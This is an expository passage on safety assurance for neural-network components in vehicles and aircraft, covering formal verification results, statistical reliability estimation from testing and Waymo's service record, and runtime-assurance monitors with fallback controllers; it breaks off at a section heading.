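The first well-known application was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and running a table that large on certified aircraft computers was a concern. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

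Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

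Because the inputs were only five physical quantities, engineers could specify sets of situations and the advice they wanted in each. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties with Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
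| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Six further properties, one network each | 6 | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 no answer | 100 hours |

Together, the runs took about ten days of computing, excluding the five that timed out. This was feasible because Reluplex avoided most of the splits. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

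The 35 violations in the second row came from a mistake in the requirement. The networks are deliberately biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to continue even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

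These results are all about the advice, and none shows that two aircraft following it will miss each other, because that depends on how the aircraft move and what advice they get next.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have become thousands of times faster since then. They compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each tool answers the same questions on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams and 24 benchmarks a year later. The tool α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered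 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it in two months.

Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on which it proved the first property.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
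|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| Small photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be provable | not given | 60 | 38 |

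An answer can be a proof or a counterexample. All 36 answers for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, so no tool proved that a property held for any of those networks.

Watson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size, but the difficulty of a proof also depends on the size of the input set and the type of network. Some verification questions about VGGNet16, a large network, allow only a single pixel to change. Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each were harder for α,β-CROWN, which answered 123 of 200 questions about them.

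The 94 percent is also a poor guide to how often an engineer with a new question would get an answer. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and its designers choose the questions and time limits. Some designers remove easy questions to make the benchmark harder, while others simplify the network so that the tools can process it. The competition's object detector, for example, is a cut-down version of YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images.

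### Wrong proofs and rounded numbers

Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool with a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, gave 955 such answers. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one.

The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. The organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than any other. The benchmark's designers had already removed the questions with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT had ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so the proofs that no other tool found need confirmation. Two other benchmarks address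 this problem. One encodes logical puzzles with known solutions, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. α,β-CROWN made its only error on the second.

Ladner and colleagues name a better remedy as a long-term goal. Each verifier would have to write its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier.

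Rounding is a more basic problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers store each number with limited digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different chips and programs add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can give slightly different outputs on two computers, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on either.

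Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result.

In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. Since 2026 a counterexample refutes a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in one fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still give a different result in another version. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.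 PyRAT can also account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Pixels and weather

Many of the image benchmarks test robustness. The set X contains every picture that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and the network must give all of them the same label. Some reliability methods use such results as evidence for failure rates, but the results are limited as statements about safety because the usual ε is tiny. For the vision transformers it is 1/255, one step on the brightness scale. A shadow that halves the brightness of a mid-grey pixel changes it by 64 steps.

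Larger limits on the change to each pixel quickly become too demanding, even for networks trained to be provable. One such network classified 84 percent of small colour pictures correctly into ten classes, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 percent of the pictures that no change of up to two steps per pixel would cause an error. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design classified 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent of the pictures. At 64 steps, X would include pictures in which every pixel had changed independently and the original object was unrecognisable, so no useful network could pass.

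Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, make the same objection about runways. Proofs about pixel noise leave out changes in lighting and skid marks. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

To address this, engineers can describe X by the change in the scene instead of the change in each pixel. Darkening is a simple example. For a given picture x and a brightness factor b, the darkened picture is b · x, and engineers can add this multiplication to the front of the network. The new network has a single input, b, and a verifier can check every value from 0.5 to 1. The resulting pictures include the one with the halved mid-grey pixel but none of the unrecognisable ones.

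Most changes in a scene have no such formula. One benchmark therefore uses a second network trained to slant handwritten digits. The best tools settled all 72 of its questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and the best tools answered 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers in two millionths of a second. Neither benchmark covers rain or darkness. The reply is right in principle, but so far the proofs cover only small or simple changes.

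### Following the loop

Proving that a vehicle stays safe requires more than a proof about a single output. A verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over the whole set, and calculates every state the vehicle could reach in the next step. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps calculated, from every state in the starting set.

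Verisig, which Cleaveland and colleagues cite as early work, analyses closed loops in which the network has smooth neurons. The sigmoid function σ, a common choice, satisfies the differential equation dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ). Engineers can therefore describe the network in the same mathematical form as the vehicle's motion and analyse both with one program. CORA and NNV, two of the tools in the competition, also analyse closed loops.

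The main technical obstacle is that the calculated sets grow. Suppose a vehicle is at most 1 metre from its line, and at every step the controller moves it back by half its distance. The position p is in [−1, 1] and the correction is in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges ignores that the correction depends on the position, so the result is [−1.5, 1.5], although the vehicle is within 0.5 metres of the line. After ten steps, the calculated range extends 58 metres to each side, while the vehicle is within a millimetre of the line.

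Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce this error by adding the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier can keep track of the dependence. They also join several steps into one large network to avoid rounding the set outwards to a grid after every step, as older methods do. In a taxiing example, the older method's final set was 175 percent larger than theirs. In an emergency-braking example with a larger image, their method could prove some starting states safe, while the older method could not prove any. For comparison, the networks in the 2023 competition for closed-loop verifiers generally had only a few dozen neurons.

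### A generator in place of the camera

Both examples take images as input, so the proof needs a set of images for every position of the vehicle. Katz and colleagues found a way to define these sets for a small network that does the same job as TaxiNet. The small network takes a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the distance p and the angle θ, which are used to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

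They trained a second network, the generator, to produce such pictures. Its inputs are p, θ and two other numbers between −1 and 1, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of a runway. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is as manageable as ACAS Xu.

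The proof divides all combinations of p and θ into small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all values of the two extra numbers. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no chain of moves starting from it leads off the runway. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds.

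The guarantee covers every picture the generator can produce, and no others. For a given position, the generator varies the picture with two numbers, which mainly have to represent differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. If no values of these numbers produce a snowy runway, the proof doesn't cover snow. It doesn't strictly cover most of the training pictures either, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator can produce. A short distance is reassuring, but the steering network could still react differently to the real picture. The comparison also doesn't include pictures from other runways.

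A poor generator can also make the proof easier. If its pictures vary too little, there are fewer chances of a counterexample, and a proof may succeed because the difficult cases are missing. Katz and colleagues had to replace their original generator with a simpler one because the verifiers of the time only worked with a simple type of network. One of the two replacements they trained showed signs of producing too little variety. Cai and colleagues accept that safety with generated pictures does not guarantee safety in the real world, and regard the method as an addition to simulation and testing.

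### Contracts for perception

Engineers can also leave the pictures out of the proof. A perception contract states how accurate the network has to be for the rest of the system to be safe. Take the vehicle that moves back by half its distance from the line, but let it use an estimate with error e instead of its true position. Its next position is

p − (p + e)/2 = (p − e)/2

If p and e are both at most B metres in size, the next position is also at most B metres from the line. So the contract "the estimate is never wrong by more than B metres" guarantees that the vehicle stays within B metres for ever. The system can therefore tolerate errors as large as the position limit, whether that limit is 8 metres or 1.5 metres.

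This proof uses only the controller and the motion, so the size of the network does not matter. The contract also gives the network's developers a clear target. Cleaveland and colleagues mention work that derives accuracy requirements for perception from the whole system's safety requirements, and related work that builds the safety requirements into training.

Someone still has to show that the network meets the contract, which again raises the problem of defining all possible pictures. Tests can show that it usually does, but the proof requires that it always does. TaxiNet's average error in distance was 1.2 metres, so it would probably violate a 1.5-metre contract on many pictures. Watson and colleagues point out that once the network fails to meet the contract, this approach cannot quantify how safe the system is. In the example, a single 3-metre error on the centre line moves the vehicle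 only 1.5 metres, which is within the limit, but the error still voids the guarantee. A probabilistic system model can account for how often and where errors happen, which is a good reason to use one for networks that sometimes make large errors.

### The software around the network

People can specify what the controller, the voter and other conventional code should do, so the main obstacle to proofs about this code has been the amount of work they take. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models could reduce this work by writing the proofs, and a separate program can check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the language model's reasoning.

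If this works for vehicle software, engineers could rule out whole classes of faults in the code around a network at lower cost. But such a proof can be narrow. It might show only that the controller's program never crashes with a memory error. The controller could still steer the wrong way, either because its own logic is wrong or because it correctly follows a wrong estimate from the network.

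## Failure rates from testing and from service

Nobody has a proof that covers every picture a car's camera will take, so engineers also have to run the system and count its failures to get the failure rates that a system model needs. But the more reliable a system is, the longer they have to wait for a failure, and a very reliable one may never fail during the test.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). Engineers who see no failure in t hours can reject the rate p with 95 percent confidence if a system that bad would have survived the test at most 5 percent of the time:

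e^(−pt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing that a failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours without a failure. The same rule applies to rates per mile or per flight.

| Target | Failure-free operation needed | Time for one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight (Pai's sign detector) | 15,000 flights | – |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (Drago and colleagues' assumed rate for complex parts) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
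| 10⁻⁸ per hour (strictest hardware limit for cars) | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic failure condition in an airliner) | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Using a fleet reduces the time needed to accumulate operating hours. A hundred cars driving continuously can log 300,000 hours in about four months, but 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would still need 34 years to log 3 billion hours.

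The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate of exactly p would fail at least once in 95 percent of such tests. It is not the probability that the system meets its target. A system with a failure rate of p/10 would still fail at least once in 26 percent of these tests. One failure raises the required time from 3/p to 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, that the test conditions match those in use, and that somebody notices every failure.

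### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing redundant parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities does not avoid the billions of hours of testing. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. A few thousand trials can show this for each program, and if they fail independently, all three fail together on one input in a billion. But a shared mistake that affects two inputs in a billion would exceed a target of one in a billion, and ruling out such a mistake by experiment takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

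In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a period without failures predicts future reliability. Someone who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from earlier products, the development process and formal proofs, but found no convincing way to use it to establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

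Simulation makes billions of hours affordable, but more simulated hours do not reduce the doubt about how well the simulator matches reality.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, showing that it was lower would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths. People commonly used these figures to argue that companies could not prove their cars safe before selling them. The distances were far beyond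 any test fleet in 2016, but by mid-2026 one company's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule does not account for what engineers know before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the details chosen without evidence can determine the result.

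Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief that evidence can support, then uses the complete prior that gives the least favourable answer among those consistent with that belief.

In one example, a company wants to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, which means a rate of at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Its engineers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that they achieved this. That confidence might be based on the car having a simple, fully verified system that can stop it, and on how often similar verified systems later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The assessor also states that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵,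 since tyres and engines fail too.

This leaves infinitely many possible priors. The one that gives the least confidence in the claim after a test with no deaths puts all the probability on two rates. It puts 90 percent on ε, the worst rate that still meets the engineers' goal. The other 10 percent goes on a rate just above p, because a car that narrowly misses the claim is the hardest bad car to detect, whereas a much worse one would probably have killed someone during the test.

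Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed record. The result after 69 million miles without a death is as follows.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of the clean record | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is ε | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| Rate is just above p | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

Confidence in the claim is 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95 percent, so the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

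The test raised the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 percent. A car slightly more dangerous than a human driver would have produced the same clean record 47 percent of the time. If the assessor starts with 10 percent confidence that the car meets the engineers' goal, the method requires 476 million miles, more than the zero-failure rule requires. The method can never support a claim of a rate below ε, however many miles the cars drive, because the assessor stated no belief about such rates.

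A single death changes the result greatly. The worst prior then moves the 90 percent from ε to the best possible rate, 10⁻¹⁵, because a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. Zhao and colleagues' formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles for the same claim, or about 0.9 billion if the assessor had set the best possible rate at 10⁻¹². Once deaths occur, the required mileage therefore depends on the assessor's choice of best possible rate, which hardly mattered before and is difficult to justify precisely.

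The example also shows that no prior is conservative in all circumstances. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one claim to assess another will get results that are too optimistic.

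The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from a log that omits the type of failure, even when they try to use it conservatively. Recording the type is difficult because, once the monitor has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it by simulation.

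### Adding up errors over the input space

The 90 percent confidence in the example has to come from evidence about the car's parts, including its networks. Dong and colleagues propose a reliability assessment model that can provide some of this evidence for a classification network. It estimates the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, in four steps.

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they measure the smallest distance between two labelled examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that.
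2. Estimate the share of inputs in use that fall into each cell. This is the operational profile. They use kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded input with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills.
3. Estimate the network's error rate in each cell by giving it random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong labels.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of inputs, and add the results.

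In symbols, the failure probability is

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall into cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there. This is Pai's sum with cells in place of single inputs.

Step 3 can also use a proof. If a verifier proves that the network correctly labels every input in part of a cell, engineers can treat all inputs in the rest of the cell as misclassified. The resulting estimate is conservative if inputs are spread evenly within the cell.

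Finding the correct label is easy for cells that contain labelled examples. If examples with different labels fall into the same cell, the model sets that cell's error rate to 1. For an empty cell, the model uses the label that the network gives most often as the correct one.

Dong and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square, where they could evaluate every cell. One of the three sets of points came from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company, and the other two were synthetic.

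| Points | Cells | Error rate on test data | Plain average over cells | Weighted by the profile | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

In the Siemens data, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two labels, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

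The upper bounds are hard to reconcile with the test errors. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the probability that the bounds are meant to limit, but for the sparse points that rate is almost ten times the upper bound. Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the network is robust, but the empty cells could also explain the gap. If the network gets a whole empty cell wrong, the majority vote gives that cell the wrong label, and the model counts every answer there as correct. Unless the test sets were very small or unrepresentative, the bounds are too low.

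When the inputs are pictures, there are far too many cells to evaluate them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these numbers, and evaluate a random sample of cells around recorded pictures.

They applied this version to a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and to a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For both robots, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading pictures. Adversarial training reduced the underwater robot's estimated failure probability. For the ground robot, it lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to 0.81, and the estimates showed that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

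Dong and colleagues wanted to base the underwater robot's target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data to do so.

They list the model's assumptions and discuss how each could fail.

| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Different labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data show how far | New data may contain closer pairs |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of input |
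| Every input in a cell has the same correct label | Some cells may cross a boundary if the estimated distance is too large |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be very poor in some regions |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural changes, for example in lighting, may follow another pattern |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | Hard to justify in practice |
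| For pictures, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the cells | The estimates of the profile and of each cell's errors may also be poor |

Dong and colleagues doubt that any other model is as rigorous with weaker assumptions. The model is still useful for comparing networks and finding regions where a network performs badly. But a wrong operational profile or wrong labels in the empty cells would bias the total, and the confidence bound on the total does not account for either error.

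### A separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations that people can name, such as "rainy night". It counts successes and failures separately for each situation, and there are far fewer situations than cells of pixels. The method is meant for networks running in shadow mode, where they process real sensor data but don't control the vehicle.

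With r successes and f failures, the estimated probability of success is (r + 1)/(r + f + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + f + 2). A situation with no data therefore has an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. If the system can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is a 0.8 probability that it was raining when a failure happened, the system adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

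Herd and colleagues tested the method on the object detector YOLOv12 with labelled pictures from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. They recorded whether the network detected each person in the pictures.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
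| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled rate is almost the same as the rate on clear days, so the much lower rate in fog can't be seen from it. The fog estimate is based on only 22 people, but its 95 percent interval, about 0.10 to 0.44, is well below the pooled rate. The interval should be wider if several of these people appeared in the same picture, because the network's errors on them would then probably be correlated.

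When Herd and colleagues combined the estimates for the individual situations, the overall estimate was 0.653, the same as the pooled estimate, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large. Part of this increase comes from the situations with little data, and the rest from uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

These detection rates aren't crash rates, since the method counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly in front of the car. Herd and colleagues name further limits. The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added, so ten conditions with three values each make 59,049, most of which would have little or no data. The method gives old observations as much weight as new ones, though the network's performance may have changed. If the system misjudges the situation, data from clear days can make the results in fog look better than they are.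 The method also cannot account for situations nobody thought to include.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Fleets in service provide evidence about the whole vehicle in real traffic. The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply the following counts.

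| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own crash counts but treat the figures for human drivers as exact. Even so, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

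The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, and those involving pedestrians from 93 to 7. Rear-end crashes fell only from 169 to 88 and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

The results have been fairly stable as mileage has increased. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. A second study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

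People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The other two outcomes in the table have no such correction, so any unreported human crashes would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

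Location matters more, as the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 1.95 in the parts of Phoenix where it drives. Waymo therefore weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but it has no data to adjust for the time of day. Its cars have also driven in hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation because the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

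The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data provide a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

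The insurer Swiss Re carried out this work with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. But outsiders can repeat the main comparison, because operators must report such crashes to the federal government and Waymo publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports from all operators of driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. It doesn't use mileage, so it cannot confirm the size of the reduction.

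### Deaths are still too rare to compare

At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover that distance with no deaths 5 percent of the time and with at most one death 20 percent of the time. Even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and a record with one death would be far from settling whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries and does not report them separately, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

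The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same percentage. A system could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that usually kills someone. The record includes only three serious crashes, so it provides almost no information about such a fault.

The record is also short compared with what numerical safety targets require. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. If a particular dangerous failure never occurred in that time, the zero-failure rule would put its rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That bound is roughly 20 times the strictest hardware limit for cars and 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

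### What happens when the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system does not change, but Waymo's record combines many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how much the service has reduced crashes so far. However, the combined record gives no direct evidence about a new release, and Waymo uses a separate process to approve each one.

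Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's safety record carries over to a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The assessor then states how confident they are that the new version is no less safe than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
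|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80 percent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the assessor requires more miles from it than from the old version. This is because the assessor had a stronger belief about the old version, which was 90 percent confidence that the engineers had met their goal of a hundredfold improvement. The worst prior also includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it dangerous. The old version's clean record fits this possibility very well, so beyond a certain point, additional miles driven by the old version increase the number required from the new one.

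The same calculation applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city. In both cases, separate evidence that the change did no harm reduces the driving needed, by about 150 million miles if it raises confidence from 80 to 99 percent.

Staged release lets a company use a new version before it has a long record. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with limited operation and expands it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why this can work. After t miles without a failure, the probability of driving another t/19 miles without one is 95 percent, so a fleet that has driven 19 million miles without a failure has a 95 percent chance of driving the next million without one. A small fleet limits the harm if the new version is worse, but it collects miles slowly, so the next update may arrive before the record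 is long enough to show a low failure rate.

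## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A company that updates its software faster than it can build up a safety record needs another reason to trust each new version. One option is to limit the harm the software can do by adding a simple, fully verified controller and a monitor that switches control to it when the learned component is about to cause harm. Engineers can then change the learned component as often as they like, provided the monitor and the simple controller stay the same.

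The unverified part of a system can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the general method, called run-time assurance.

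### Simplex and the aviation standard

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

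A steering command is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and allows the command if it could. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is complex. A second controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions that this controller can handle.

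ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of this edition, which they helped to write. The run-time assurance design has four verified parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects which function has control, and one or more recovery functions that take over. These parts must meet the assurance level that the network's task would require, but the recovery function can be much less capable than the network. In one example, it simply ends the flight of a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area.

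### What engineers have to prove

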